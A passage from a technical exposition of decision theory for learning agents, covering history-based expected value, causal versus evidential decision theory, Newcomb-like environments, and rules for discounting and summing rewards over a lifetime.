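Boutilier and colleagues' definition of expected value needs the probability of each history under a policy, and μ now makes it possible to calculate this. Let π(*a* | *h*) be the probability that the policy chooses action *a* after history *h*, and write *h<sub><k</sub>* for the history before cycle *k*. Then

$$\Pr(h\mid\pi,\mu)=\prod_{k=1}^{m}\pi(a_k\mid h_{<k})\,\mu(e_k\mid h_{<k}\,a_k).$$

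The agent and the environment contribute alternate factors. For a policy that doesn't randomize, the agent's factors are all 1 or 0, and the zeros remove every history that contains an action the policy wouldn't have taken. The value after a history *h<sub><k</sub>* is then

$$V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<k})=\sum_{e_k\ldots e_m}(r_k+\ldots+r_m)\;\mu(e_k\ldots e_m\mid h_{<k},\,a_k\ldots a_m),$$

where π supplies each action. For FAR-FAR, the sum has three terms: 0.81 × 4 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 3.42.

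Changing the policy changes the agent's factors but not the environment's, so the same description of the environment can be used to compare all policies.

### Choosing and averaging in turn

The sum over histories evaluates one policy at a time. To find the best one directly, start with a life of two cycles. By the time it chooses *a*<sub>2</sub>, the agent knows *a*<sub>1</sub> and *e*<sub>1</sub>, so it should pick the action with the highest expected *r*<sub>2</sub>. Looking ahead to that choice, it should pick the *a*<sub>1</sub> that achieves

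$$\max_{a_1}\sum_{e_1}\mu(e_1\mid a_1)\Bigl[r_1+\max_{a_2}\sum_{e_2}\mu(e_2\mid a_1e_1a_2)\,r_2\Bigr].$$

This is the Bellman equation with histories as states, and it takes two steps to turn it into a single formula. The reward *r*<sub>1</sub> doesn't depend on *a*<sub>2</sub> or *e*<sub>2</sub>, and the probabilities of *e*<sub>2</sub> add up to 1, so *r*<sub>1</sub> can move inside the inner sum. The factor μ(*e*<sub>1</sub> | *a*<sub>1</sub>) is never negative and doesn't depend on *a*<sub>2</sub> either, so it can move inside the inner maximum without changing which action wins. There it combines with the other factor into a joint probability. With *m* cycles, the result is

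$$\max_{a_1}\sum_{e_1}\max_{a_2}\sum_{e_2}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}(r_1+\ldots+r_m)\;\mu(e_1\ldots e_m\mid a_1\ldots a_m).$$

The agent maximizes over an action, averages over the response, maximizes over the next action, and so on. Hutter points out that this is essentially the expectimax algorithm, which programmers use for games with dice. The second step of the derivation relies on the chronological condition, because if the first response could depend on *a*<sub>2</sub>, there would be no single number μ(*e*<sub>1</sub> | *a*<sub>1</sub>) to move.

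The order of the average and the maximum matters because it determines what the agent knows when it chooses. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for correctly naming the side on which a fair coin has landed. If it sees the coin in one cycle and names the side in the next, the average comes before the maximum, and the value is ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1. If it has to name the side before seeing the coin, the maximum comes before the average, and the value is ½ whichever side it names. Choosing later never lowers the value, since the agent can ignore what it has seen.

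The same difference appears in the robot example. Averaging over the robot's four deterministic environments and then choosing a plan gives 3.42. If a perfect forecaster told the robot which environment it was in, it could choose the best plan for each: FAR-FAR for 4, FAR-NEAR for 3, NEAR-FAR for 3 or NEAR-NEAR for 2. The average would then be 0.81 × 4 + 0.09 × 3 + 0.09 × 3 + 0.01 × 2 = 3.80, so the forecast would raise the robot's average reward by 0.38. A designer who mistakenly put the maximum inside the average would assume the robot had this forecast and overestimate its future reward.

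### Acting and observing that one acts

In μ(*e* | *h*, *a*), the action is to the right of the bar, where an observed fact normally goes in probability theory, but taking an action is different from learning that someone took it.

Suppose it rains on half of all days, whatever the robots do. Past robots took an umbrella on 90% of wet days and 10% of dry days. Out of 100 days, they took one on 45 wet days and 5 dry days, so anyone who sees one of these robots with an umbrella should put the chance of rain at 45/50, or 0.9. A new robot that picks up an umbrella without looking outside learns nothing about the weather by doing so, and should still put the chance of rain at 0.5.

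Confusing the two probabilities of rain can reverse a decision. Suppose the robot's reward on a dry day is 10, or 9 if it carries an umbrella, and its reward on a wet day is 5 with an umbrella and 0 without. If the chance of rain is 0.5 whatever the robot does, taking the umbrella has an expected reward of 7 and leaving it has an expected reward of 5. But in the records, it rained on 90% of the days with an umbrella and 10% of the days without. A robot that uses these frequencies calculates 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 9 = 5.4 for taking the umbrella and 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 for leaving it. It wrongly treats leaving the umbrella as making rain less likely, so it goes without one and earns 5 on average instead of the 9 it expected.

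Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, express the distinction with a hidden state *s*, here the weather, which may influence both the action and the response:

$$P(s,a,e)=P(s)\,P(a\mid s)\,P(e\mid s,a).$$

*Evidential decision theory* treats the action under consideration as evidence, so it uses ordinary conditional probabilities. *Causal decision theory* treats the action as an intervention, written do(*a*). An intervention deletes the factor *P*(*a* | *s*), which describes how the hidden state normally influences the choice. The two theories then assign these probabilities to a response:

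$$P(e\mid a)=\sum_s P(e\mid s,a)\,P(s\mid a),\qquad P(e\mid do(a))=\sum_s P(e\mid s,a)\,P(s).$$

The evidential and causal formulas differ only in the weight they give the hidden state. The evidential formula uses *P*(rain | umbrella) = 0.9, and the causal formula uses *P*(rain) = 0.5.

An agent can still learn from the results of its actions. *A Unified Framework for Resource-Bounded Autonomous Agents Interacting with Unknown Environments* (Ortega, 2010) illustrates this with two urns. At first, the left urn holds one white and three black balls, and the right urn holds three white and one black. The urns are swapped, unseen, with probability ½. A random device then selects the left position with probability ¾ if the urns were not swapped and ¼ if they were, and a ball is drawn from the selected urn.

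If an observer sees the device select the left position, the probability that the urns have stayed put rises to ¾, and the probability of a black ball is 5/8. If she instead overrides the device and chooses the left position herself, her choice is no evidence about the swap, so both probabilities are ½. If the ball then turns out to be black, the probability that the urns have stayed put rises to ¾. Ortega's rule is that an agent should condition on its observations, but treat each of its own actions as an intervention before conditioning on it. He adds that the distinction makes no difference to an agent that knows its own deterministic policy, because its actions are then functions of what it has observed.

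For longer lives, Everitt and colleagues keep the recursion behind the alternating formula and change only the probabilities inside it. Given a history *h*, the causal agent predicts the next response with

$$\mu(e\mid h,do(a))=\sum_s\mu(s\mid h)\,\mu(e\mid s,h,a),$$

while an evidential agent replaces μ(*s* | *h*) with μ(*s* | *h*, *a*). It could also condition on its whole future policy instead of only the next action, so evidential decision theory has two sequential versions. Causal decision theory has only one, because Everitt and colleagues prove that intervening on all the future actions gives the same prediction for the next response as intervening on the next action alone.

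Everitt and colleagues disagree with Ortega about past actions. Ortega's agent continues to treat its actions as interventions after it has taken them, while their causal agent intervenes only on the action it is considering and counts earlier ones as evidence about the hidden state. Suppose the weather stays the same for two days, and on the first day the robot takes an umbrella but never finds out whether it rained. For the second day, Ortega's rule keeps the chance of rain at 0.5. The formula of Everitt and colleagues puts it at 0.9, because in their model the weather influenced this robot's choice as it influenced its predecessors' choices. Whether such an influence exists is a fact about the robot that cannot be derived from the value formula.

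The problem disappears when nothing hidden influences both action and response. If past robots chose by looking at the clouds, and the records and the new robot's history both include the clouds, the umbrella adds no information. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) makes this point about sequence models, the kind of program behind large language models. Such a model can act by predicting what an agent would do next, but if the recorded agents had information the model lacks, it will wrongly treat its own actions as evidence about its task. The paper calls these errors "delusions".

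Hutter's definition doesn't rule out this error, because it takes the probabilities for each action as given, and the 0.9 from the records satisfies the chronological condition just as well as 0.5 does. The designer therefore has to know the causal structure or find it by experiment. *Subjective Causality* (2024) offers another source for this structure by showing that a person's preferences among interventions, if they satisfy certain axioms, determine a causal model, probabilities and utilities. So far this result covers only single decisions, not sequences of them.

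### Environments that respond to the policy

Some environments react to what an agent is disposed to do, even before it acts. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, in which an agent can take either an opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both the opaque box and a transparent box containing $1,000 ("two-boxing"). The opaque box contains $1,000,000 if a reliable predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if the predictor expected the agent to take both.

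Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, point out that Newcomb's problem can be an ordinary MDP if the predictor foresees the *action* with a fixed accuracy and the agent cannot randomize unpredictably. With an accuracy of 99%, one-boxing has an expected reward of $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. These figures use the evidential probabilities. A causal decision theorist would reply that the contents of the box no longer depend on the choice, so the million should have the same probability in both calculations, and two-boxing always brings $1,000 more. As in the umbrella example, the answer depends on which probabilities go into the formula.

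The approach no longer works if the agent can look into the opaque box before choosing, because the observation then comes before the action it depends on. This violates the chronological condition.

In the version that Bell and colleagues study, the predictor responds to the policy. Let *p* be the probability with which the policy one-boxes. One-boxing earns 10 with probability *p* and otherwise 0, and two-boxing earns 15 with probability *p* and otherwise 5. Under any fixed policy, two-boxing earns 5 more on average. But the expected reward of the whole policy is

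$$p\cdot 10p+(1-p)(5+10p)=5+5p,$$

which is highest at *p* = 1. The best policy always one-boxes and earns 10, while a policy that always two-boxes earns 5.

Hutter assumes that the environment's factors stay the same when the policy changes, and ensures this by giving the agent and the environment work tapes that the other cannot read. A predictor that inspects the agent's program breaks this rule, so each factor μ(*e* | *h*, *a*) becomes μ(*e* | *h*, *a*, π). The sum over histories still gives every policy a value, 5 + 5*p* in this case. But the alternating formula, which picks actions one at a time, no longer finds the best policy, because changing one action changes the policy and therefore the probabilities of all the responses. Bell and colleagues note that the optimal policy in their Newcomb problem doesn't satisfy the Bellman equation.

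An agent can also need to randomize to maximize its expected reward, which never happens in an MDP. In the Death in Damascus problem, Death predicts the agent's policy and waits in Damascus or Aleppo, wherever he expects the agent to be. The agent earns 10 if it is in the other city and 0 if they meet. If it stays in Damascus with probability *p*, its expected reward is 20*p*(1 − *p*). This is 0 if the agent always chooses the same city and reaches its maximum of 5 if the agent flips a fair coin.

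The environment can respond to what the agent would do in a situation that never arises. One example environment in *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) simulates the agent after each action to check whether it would have acted the same way if all its past rewards had been 0. The reward is 1 if so and −1 if not. This rewards the agent for ignoring its past rewards, so an agent that learns the pattern from those rewards and changes its actions as a result can be penalized for doing so.

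Bell and colleagues give self-driving cars as a practical example. Suppose a company has a car choose at random each day between careful and aggressive driving, and other drivers don't know which it has chosen. This experiment may well favour careful driving. But once many such cars are on the road and people know that they avoid risks, some drivers will cut them off, and the careful cars will take longer and lose part of their safety advantage. The experiment correctly measured the effect of careful driving while other drivers didn't know the policy, but the effect changes once the policy is adopted and they learn of it.

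### Learning in such environments

Bell and colleagues study how ordinary learning programs behave in an environment like this. The programs estimate each action's future reward from experience and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues call a policy *ratifiable* if every action it takes is a best action, given that the agent follows this policy. Their main theorem is that if the estimates become accurate and the program ends up choosing only the actions with the highest estimates, it can settle only on a ratifiable policy.

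In this Newcomb problem, the only ratifiable policy is to two-box every time. A program that one-boxes but keeps exploring learns that two-boxing earns 15 instead of 10. As it switches to two-boxing, the predictor adjusts and the program's reward falls to 5, so it can never settle on one-boxing, the optimal policy.

Bell and colleagues also prove that a ratifiable policy always exists if the environment's responses vary continuously with the policy, but programs may fail to reach it. In Death in Damascus, a common type of program that nearly always takes the action with the highest estimate cannot settle, because it never mixes the actions evenly. They also construct a three-action problem in which even a program that randomizes more smoothly almost surely never settles, under mild conditions on how it learns. However, in simulations of a variant of Death in Damascus where the only ratifiable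 policy is also the best one, programs that reduced their randomness slowly enough reliably found it.

The program's behavior depends heavily on what it assigns values to. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work in which learners that assign values to whole policies usually learn the policy that evidential decision theory recommends. The agents in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, which learn only from rewards they actually receive, also generally act as evidential decision theory recommends.

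Research on "performative" reinforcement learning makes a similar distinction, approaching it more practically. In *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Huang (2025) let both the transition probabilities and the rewards depend on the policy in use. A *performatively stable* policy is the best one for the environment it brings about, while a *performatively optimal* policy earns the most once the environment has responded to it. In Bell and colleagues' Newcomb problem, two-boxing is stable and earns 5, while one-boxing is optimal and earns 10. According to Chen and Huang, all previous work in this field looked for stable policies by repeatedly putting a policy into use, observing how the environment responded, and retraining to find the best policy for that environment.

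Their own algorithm tries small changes to the policy, estimates how each affects the total value including the environment's response, and moves towards higher values. They prove that it comes close to an optimal policy in polynomial time, which none of the earlier methods did. The proof requires the environment to change smoothly with the policy and the agent to visit every state often enough. It also requires adding a bonus for random behaviour to the reward, which has to be large compared with the environment's sensitivity to the policy. The guarantee therefore applies to reward plus bonus, and is less informative about reward alone when the environment reacts more strongly.

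*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent that evaluates whole policies on a Newcomb problem with $1 in the transparent box and up to $10 in the opaque one. The predictor's accuracy α ranged from 0.5 (guessing) to 1. Increasing the probability of one-boxing by Δp adds 10(2α − 1)Δp dollars to the expected contents of the opaque box but forgoes Δp dollars from the transparent one. One-boxing is therefore better when α is above 0.55, and the agent switched to it at that point. But the programmers had given the agent the payoffs and the accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. The experiment confirms that evaluating policies gives the right answer once the predictor is part of the model, but it doesn't show how an agent could discover that there is a predictor.

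*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes how the transition probabilities one player faces keep changing while the others learn, so its estimates may not converge even with unlimited data. The player's stored experience also comes from a time when the others behaved differently. An MDP doesn't fit this situation because its transition probabilities depend only on the current state. Hutter's definition still applies, because μ may depend on the whole history, including the moves an opponent has seen and adapted to. The definition fails only when others know something about the policy that the agent's past actions haven't revealed, for example because they have read the agent's code.

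### Replies

Many decision theorists see no problem to fix, because on the causal view two-boxing is rational and Newcomb's predictor rewards irrational agents. Everitt and colleagues cite a 2009 survey of 931 respondents in which 31.4% favoured two-boxing and 21.3% one-boxing.

An evidential agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem, but it has trouble with cases like the umbrella. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. Stroking a kitten is pleasant and doesn't cause infection, but infected people do it more often, so an evidential agent refuses. They programmed the three sequential agents and compared them on five problems. In one version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can first pay $300,000 for a contract that makes it pay $2,000 if it takes both boxes. In a version of the kitten problem, the agent can first pay a doctor to test for the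 parasite and remove it, and then may or may not meet a kitten.

| Problem | Evidential, next action | Evidential, whole policy | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb | one box | one box | two boxes |
| Newcomb with a contract | doesn't sign, one box | doesn't sign, one box | signs, one box |
| Newcomb with a chance to look | doesn't look, one box | doesn't look, one box | indifferent to looking, two boxes |
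| Kitten | doesn't stroke it | doesn't stroke it | strokes it |
| Kitten with a doctor | doctor, doesn't stroke it | no doctor, doesn't stroke it | doctor, strokes it |

The agent that conditions on its whole policy skips the doctor because it knows that it would leave a kitten alone, takes this as a sign of good health, and concludes that it doesn't need a test. Everitt and colleagues judge a theory by how much utility its agents obtain. By that standard, one-boxing and stroking the kitten are both right, but neither theory recommends both.

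Treating an action as evidence also poses a problem. Everitt and colleagues have to assume that the agent's model gives every action a positive probability, because the agent cannot condition on an action that has zero probability. *Embedded Agency* (2019) observes that an agent that knew its own source code and all the logical consequences would already know what it was going to do.

A more direct fix is to treat the whole policy as a single action taken before anything else happens. The predictor's response then comes after the "action", so the chronological condition holds again and the formula reduces to one maximum followed by one average. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) sets up decision problems this way: the agent chooses a policy, and a function of that policy determines how each of its "dependants" behaves. A dependant that always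 behaves like the agent is in effect a copy of it.

However, the policy that is best in advance may not look best later. Once the predictor has filled the box, an agent that reconsiders its choice causally will want to take both boxes, and a good predictor will have predicted this. The causal agent in the table therefore pays for a contract, but only if it can sign before the prediction.

The way people assign rewards can also affect which decision theory describes an agent's behavior. Oesterheld (2019) considers an agent that tries to maximize the score it gets from an overseer. If the overseer bases the score on the expected utility of the agent's action, the overseer too must calculate that utility causally or evidentially. In some situations, the agent's behavior follows the overseer's decision theory rather than its own.

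Schmidhuber's utility formula can account for a predictor because it is conditional on the machine's entire state, including its program, and the environment may respond to all of it. Suppose a Gödel machine's program would two-box, a predictor is about to scan it, and the axioms describe the predictor correctly. The target theorem then includes the effect of a rewrite on the prediction, so the machine may be able to prove that it should install a one-boxing program before the scan. After the scan, the contents of the box are part of *Env*, and a rewrite that restores two-boxing would add $1,000. A predictor that foresaw this second rewrite would leave the box empty, so the first rewrite would also have to prevent the machine from changing back to get the million.

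## Adding rewards up over a lifetime

The two-hour robot's total reward is the sum of its rewards, but other agents may run for decades or for a time nobody knows in advance. Different rules for combining their rewards into one number can lead to very different behaviour.

Suppose an agent may stop once, in any cycle *t*, and receives a reward of 1 − 1/*t* when it does. All its other rewards are 0. Stopping in cycle 2 earns 0.5 and stopping in cycle 100 earns 0.99. Stopping one cycle later always earns a little more, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) uses this problem to compare rules for adding up rewards.

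### Five rules for one stream of rewards

If the agent's last cycle *m* is known, the obvious rule is the plain sum from the present cycle *k* onwards:

$$V_k=r_k+r_{k+1}+\ldots+r_m.$$

The agent then stops in cycle *m* and receives 1 − 1/*m*. A plain sum gives early and late rewards equal weight, so the agent postpones its reward for as long as this raises the total. In another of Hutter's examples, √*l* consecutive days of work earn *l* days of holiday, and each day of holiday gives a reward of 1. An agent that lives for 110 days does best by working for 10 days and then taking 100 days off, for a total reward of 100. Alternating 2 days of work with 4 days of holiday would give 72.

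The plain sum causes trouble when there is no last cycle. In the stopping problem, no policy is best, because stopping one cycle later always earns more. If we take the best policy for each *m* and let *m* grow, the agent never stops, or in the other example works forever, and its total reward is 0. Hutter discusses this under the heading "Immortal agents are lazy".

More often, the length of the agent's life is finite but uncertain. Suppose it survives each cycle with probability γ. The chance that it is still there to collect *r<sub>i</sub>* is then γ<sup>*i*−*k*</sup>, and its expected total is

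$$V_k=\sum_{i=k}^{\infty}\gamma^{\,i-k}\,r_i .$$

Economists and programmers use the same formula, which they call *geometric discounting*, to give earlier rewards more weight even when the agent is in no danger of dying. In the stopping problem, waiting one more cycle raises the reward slightly but multiplies its weight by γ, so waiting is worthwhile only while *t*²(1 − γ) is less than 1. The agent stops in cycle 4 and receives 0.75 if γ = 0.9, but stops in cycle 32 and receives about 0.97 if γ = 0.999.

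A *sliding horizon* counts only the next *h* cycles:

$$V_k=r_k+\ldots+r_{k+h-1}.$$

Chess programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead work this way. With a horizon of *h* = 2, the agent compares stopping now with stopping in the next cycle, and decides to wait. In the next cycle its horizon has also moved forward by one, so it makes the same comparison and waits again, which means it never stops and never receives any reward.

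The *long-run average* is

$$\lim_{m\to\infty}\frac{r_1+\ldots+r_m}{m}.$$

The average reward per cycle can distinguish between streams whose sums are both infinite, such as 1 per cycle and 2 per cycle. However, it is unaffected by anything that happens in a finite stretch of time, so an agent could waste its first million cycles without lowering its average. In the stopping problem, every policy has an average of 0. The average works better in the holiday problem. An agent that works for *n* days and then takes *n*² days off, for *n* = 1, 2, 3 and so on, spends an ever larger share of its time on holiday, and its average approaches 1, the highest possible.

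| Rule | When the agent stops | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Sum up to a known last cycle, *m* = 100 | cycle 100 | 0.99 |
| Sum with no last cycle | no best policy | – |
| Geometric discounting, γ = 0.9 | cycle 4 | 0.75 |
| Sliding horizon of two cycles | never | 0 |
| Long-run average | all policies tie | – |

An agent with an uncertain lifespan has the same best policy as one with geometric discounting, but different results. An immortal agent with γ = 0.9 is sure to receive its 0.75, but a mortal agent that survives each cycle with probability 0.9 reaches cycle 4 only 73% of the time.

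To avoid choosing between sums and averages, Bowling and colleagues prefer one policy to another if, from some cycle onwards, its expected total reward so far is always at least as high. Under this rule, a policy with a higher long-run average always ranks higher. In the stopping problem, stopping later ranks above stopping earlier, so there is still no best policy.

### Plans the agent later abandons

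The agent with the sliding horizon fails because it never carries out its plan to stop in the next cycle. Economists call this *time inconsistency*, and people show it too. Many prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but 30 days later they would rather have $100 immediately than $110 a day later.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, determine exactly which rules avoid this problem. They write *d<sub>t</sub><sup>k</sup>* for the weight that an agent in cycle *k* gives to a reward in cycle *t*. The weights are time-consistent if, in every environment, the policy that is best by the weights of one cycle remains best by the weights of later cycles. Their theorem says that this holds exactly when, for each *k*, there is a constant α<sub>*k*</sub> such that

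$$d^{\,k}_t=\alpha_k\,d^{\,1}_t\quad\text{for all }t\ge k.$$

As the agent ages, it may scale all its remaining weights up or down together, but it may not change the ratio between any two of them.

Scaling all the weights by the same positive number cannot change which policy is best, so the condition is sufficient. It is also necessary. Suppose the agent used to give cycle 11 half the weight of cycle 10, but now gives it 0.9 times the weight of cycle 10. The agent can have a reward of 1 in cycle 10 or a reward of 1.5 in cycle 11. It used to prefer the earlier reward, because 1.5 in cycle 11 counted as only 0.75 in cycle 10. Now it prefers the later reward, which counts as 1.35.

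A fixed last cycle passes this test, because the weights are 1 up to *m* and 0 afterwards at every age. A sliding horizon of two cycles fails it, because a reward in cycle 3 has weight 0 when the agent is in cycle 1 and weight 1 when it is in cycle 2. *Hyperbolic* discounting, which economists use to model human impatience, also fails. It divides a reward by 1 + κ × (the delay). With κ = 0.2 per day, an agent prefers $110 in 31 days (worth 15.3) to $100 in 30 days (worth 14.3), but 30 days later it prefers the $100 (worth 100) to the $110 (worth 91.7).

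If the weights depend only on the delay, geometric discounting is the only consistent choice. Each extra cycle of delay must reduce the weight by the same factor, or the relative weight of two rewards would change as they came closer. The economist Robert Strotz proved this for continuous time in 1955.

An uncertain lifetime also satisfies the theorem, whatever its distribution, provided the agent's actions don't affect it. The weight of a cycle is the probability that the agent survives to reach it. When the agent survives another cycle, the probabilities of reaching all later cycles rise by the same factor. In the earlier example of a life that lasts either 1 or 9 steps, steps 2 to 9 each have a weight of ½ at the start and 1 once the agent survives the first step.

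Everitt and colleagues call time inconsistency "an artifact of bad planning", because the agent wrongly predicts its own actions. An agent that predicts them correctly can do better, even with inconsistent weights. In the stopping problem with a two-cycle horizon, it should wait if it knows it would stop in the next cycle, and stop if it knows it would wait in the next cycle. One plan that meets both conditions is to stop in even cycles and wait in odd ones, so the agent stops in cycle 2 and gets 0.5. Lattimore and Hutter use game theory to prove that such an agent always has a rational policy. They also point out that the agent might benefit from committing itself in advance.

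Small inconsistencies do little harm. Lattimore and Hutter prove a limit on the loss that depends on how much the weights change from cycle to cycle, so rounding errors in geometric weights cannot cause endless waiting. They add that serious inconsistency seems rare in game-playing programs with a fixed search depth, presumably because few games reward delay as the stopping problem does.

### How far ahead a discounted agent looks

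Geometric discounting limits how far the agent looks ahead, even though it has no last cycle. Hutter measures this limit by the *effective horizon*, the number of cycles after which at most half of the total weight is left. With γ = 0.95, it is 14 cycles, whatever the agent's age. For any fixed γ, some tasks need a longer horizon. For example, an effective horizon of 5 is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. The designer cannot raise γ as the agent gets older without losing time consistency.

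Hutter instead attaches the weights to the cycles rather than to the delay. If cycle *i* always has weight 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)), the ratios between weights never change, so the agent is consistent. The weights from cycle *k* onwards add up to 1/*k*, and those from cycle 2*k* onwards add up to half of that, so the effective horizon is *k* cycles and grows with age. Hutter remarks that people who are *k* years old also seem to plan for roughly the next *k* years.

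This rule does badly on the stopping problem because the agent has to decide early, when its horizon is still short. Stopping in cycle 2 is worth 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/12, while stopping in cycle 3 is worth 1/12 × 2/3 = 1/18. The agent therefore stops in cycle 2 and gets a reward of 1/2.

Hutter compares discounted values with long-run averages by dividing the discounted sum of future rewards by the total remaining weight, which makes it a weighted average. He proves that if this weighted average and the long-run average both have limits as the agent ages, the limits are equal in every environment. But either limit can fail to exist. If the rewards alternate 1, 0, 1, 0, the long-run average is ½, but with γ = 0.9 the weighted average alternates between about 0.53 and 0.47. If the rewards come in alternating runs of ones and zeros, each twice as long as the last, the average reward so far keeps moving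 between about ⅓ and ⅔.

### When the expected value exists

A policy's expected value may not exist, and even if every policy has one, there may be no best policy. In the stopping problem, every policy has a definite total between 0 and 1, but no total is the highest. The designer could accept a nearly best policy, such as stopping in cycle 100, whose total is within 0.01 of the upper limit.

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter makes four assumptions that rule out both problems. The agent has finitely many possible inputs and actions, its rewards lie between 0 and some maximum, and its horizon is finite. The expected value then exists because it is a sum of finitely many bounded terms, and a best action exists because there are only finitely many to choose from.

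The horizon can be infinite if the rewards are bounded and the weights have a finite sum, as geometric weights do. For weights with an infinite sum, Lattimore and Hutter assume that the expected remaining reward under each policy shrinks to zero over time. This assumption, as written, is too weak to guarantee a best policy. Every policy in the stopping problem satisfies it, because a policy earns nothing after it stops, and one that never stops earns nothing at all. To guarantee a best policy, the remaining reward would have to shrink at a common rate for all policies.

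*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives a condition that also covers utilities that are not sums of rewards. The utility must be *continuous*, which means that histories that agree for long enough must have nearly equal utilities. The utility in the stopping problem is not continuous, because waiting forever is worth 0 while waiting for a million cycles and then stopping is worth almost 1, even though the two histories are the same for those million cycles. Bounded rewards with summable weights avoid such jumps, because after enough cycles the remaining rewards can change the total only slightly.

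Unbounded utilities cause more serious trouble. Suppose that environment number *n* has probability 1/2<sup>*n*</sup> and pays 2<sup>*n*</sup>. Each environment then adds 1 to the expected value, so the expected value is infinite. de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, proves that an agent that considers every computable environment cannot avoid this if its utility is unbounded. His argument has four premises:

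1. The utility depends only on the infinite sequence of the agent's perceptions.
2. Every computable environment has a positive probability.
3. A program can calculate a positive lower bound for each of these probabilities from a description of the environment.
4. The utility has no upper limit, and a program can find finite sequences of perceptions that guarantee a utility above any given number.

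By the fourth premise, any program that prints a number can be turned into an environment that is consistent with the agent's history so far and delivers at least that much utility, whatever the agent does. Let *B*(*n*) be the largest number that any of the first *n* programs prints. *B* exceeds every computable function infinitely often, because some program computes each such function. By the third premise, the environments' probabilities cannot shrink faster than some computable rate. So infinitely many environments deliver utility greater than 1 divided by their probability, and each adds at least 1 to the expected utility. The expected utility of every policy is then either infinite or undefined. If utility is unbounded both above and below, the expected utility is undefined, and the agent has no basis for comparing policies.

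De Blanc finds the first premise the less plausible one. He compares it to assuming that people care only about their perceptions of family and friends, not the family and friends themselves. Without this premise, his proof no longer applies, but the expected utility might still not exist. He also considers excluding some of the computable environments or using an uncomputable utility function. He suggests that the simplest solution is a bounded utility function, which guarantees that the expected utility exists.

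Even if the reward per cycle is bounded, the total can grow without limit when a life can be arbitrarily long. Schmidhuber's gasoline robot has a bounded total because it lives at most 100 years. With rewards between 0 and 1 and geometric discounting by a factor γ < 1, the total cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ).

### Can a reward sum express every goal?

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis*, which says that all goals can be thought of as maximizing the expected sum of a reward signal. Bowling and colleagues point out that von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions are enough to make this true if the reward may depend on the whole history. The reward for each step is then the amount by which that step changes the utility of the history so far. But an agent would have to remember its entire past to calculate this reward.

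Bowling and colleagues therefore ask when the reward can depend on the latest step alone. Their theorem says that a preference between probability distributions over histories satisfies five axioms if and only if there are a reward *r*(*x*) and a discount γ(*x*) between 0 and 1 for each step *x*, such that the preference ranks distributions by the expected value of

$$u(x\cdot h)=r(x)+\gamma(x)\,u(h).$$

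Here *x*·*h* is the history that begins with step *x* and continues with *h*, and the empty history has utility 0. Four of the axioms are von Neumann and Morgenstern's. The fifth, *temporal γ-indifference*, requires the person to be indifferent between two lotteries, for any step *x* and any futures *A* and *B*:

$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(x)}(x\cdot A)+\tfrac{\gamma(x)}{1+\gamma(x)}B\;\sim\;\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(x)}(x\cdot B)+\tfrac{\gamma(x)}{1+\gamma(x)}A.$$

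When γ(*x*) = 1, each lottery is a fair coin flip between *A* and *B*, and the person doesn't care which future has the extra step in front of it. In general, the indifference in terms of utilities is *u*(*x*·*A*) − *u*(*x*·*B*) = γ(*x*)(*u*(*A*) − *u*(*B*)). This is the earlier condition for adding rewards, where each step's factor is the same for every pair of futures.

The owner who has no use for more than 2 units violates this axiom. On its own, a successful FAR trip is worth 2 to her, a NEAR trip 1 and no trip 0. After one NEAR trip, the totals are worth 2, 2 and 1. The difference between FAR and NEAR falls from 1 to 0, while the difference between NEAR and no trip stays at 1, so no single scaling factor accounts for both changes. The robot can still pursue her goal if its state includes how much it has already earned.

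Taking a step can also reverse a preference. Bowling and colleagues discuss a goal that requires an agent to take two different actions in successive states, in either order. Once it has taken action 1, action 2 is better, and vice versa. A discount factor between 0 and 1 cannot reverse a preference. Here, too, the remedy is to add information about the past to the state.

They make the same diagnosis for goals that penalize variance, but it is incomplete here. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Always choosing 1 gives an average total of 1.5 with a variance of 0.25, while choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1. If the score is the average minus 3 times the variance, the second policy scores higher, 1 against 0.75. The best choice depends on the first reward, so the state has to include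 it. But this score also violates independence, because it ranks a certain 2 above a certain 1, yet ranks a certain 1 above a coin flip between 1 and 2. Enlarging the state makes it possible to reproduce the best policy in this problem, but no sum of rewards can reproduce the whole ranking.

Later work extends the theorem or questions its premises. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives necessary and sufficient conditions under which a reward on single steps can express each of several kinds of goal, and argues that learning with several rewards can do things that one reward cannot. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* points out that the axioms also exclude values that have no common scale.

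Some people want strict priorities, such as never accepting any extra risk of injury for a faster delivery. Such a priority violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's condition about mixtures of better and worse lotteries, because no chance of a faster delivery makes up for even the smallest extra risk. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) develops axioms for *lexicographic* MDPs, which rank policies by the most important reward and use the others only to break ties.

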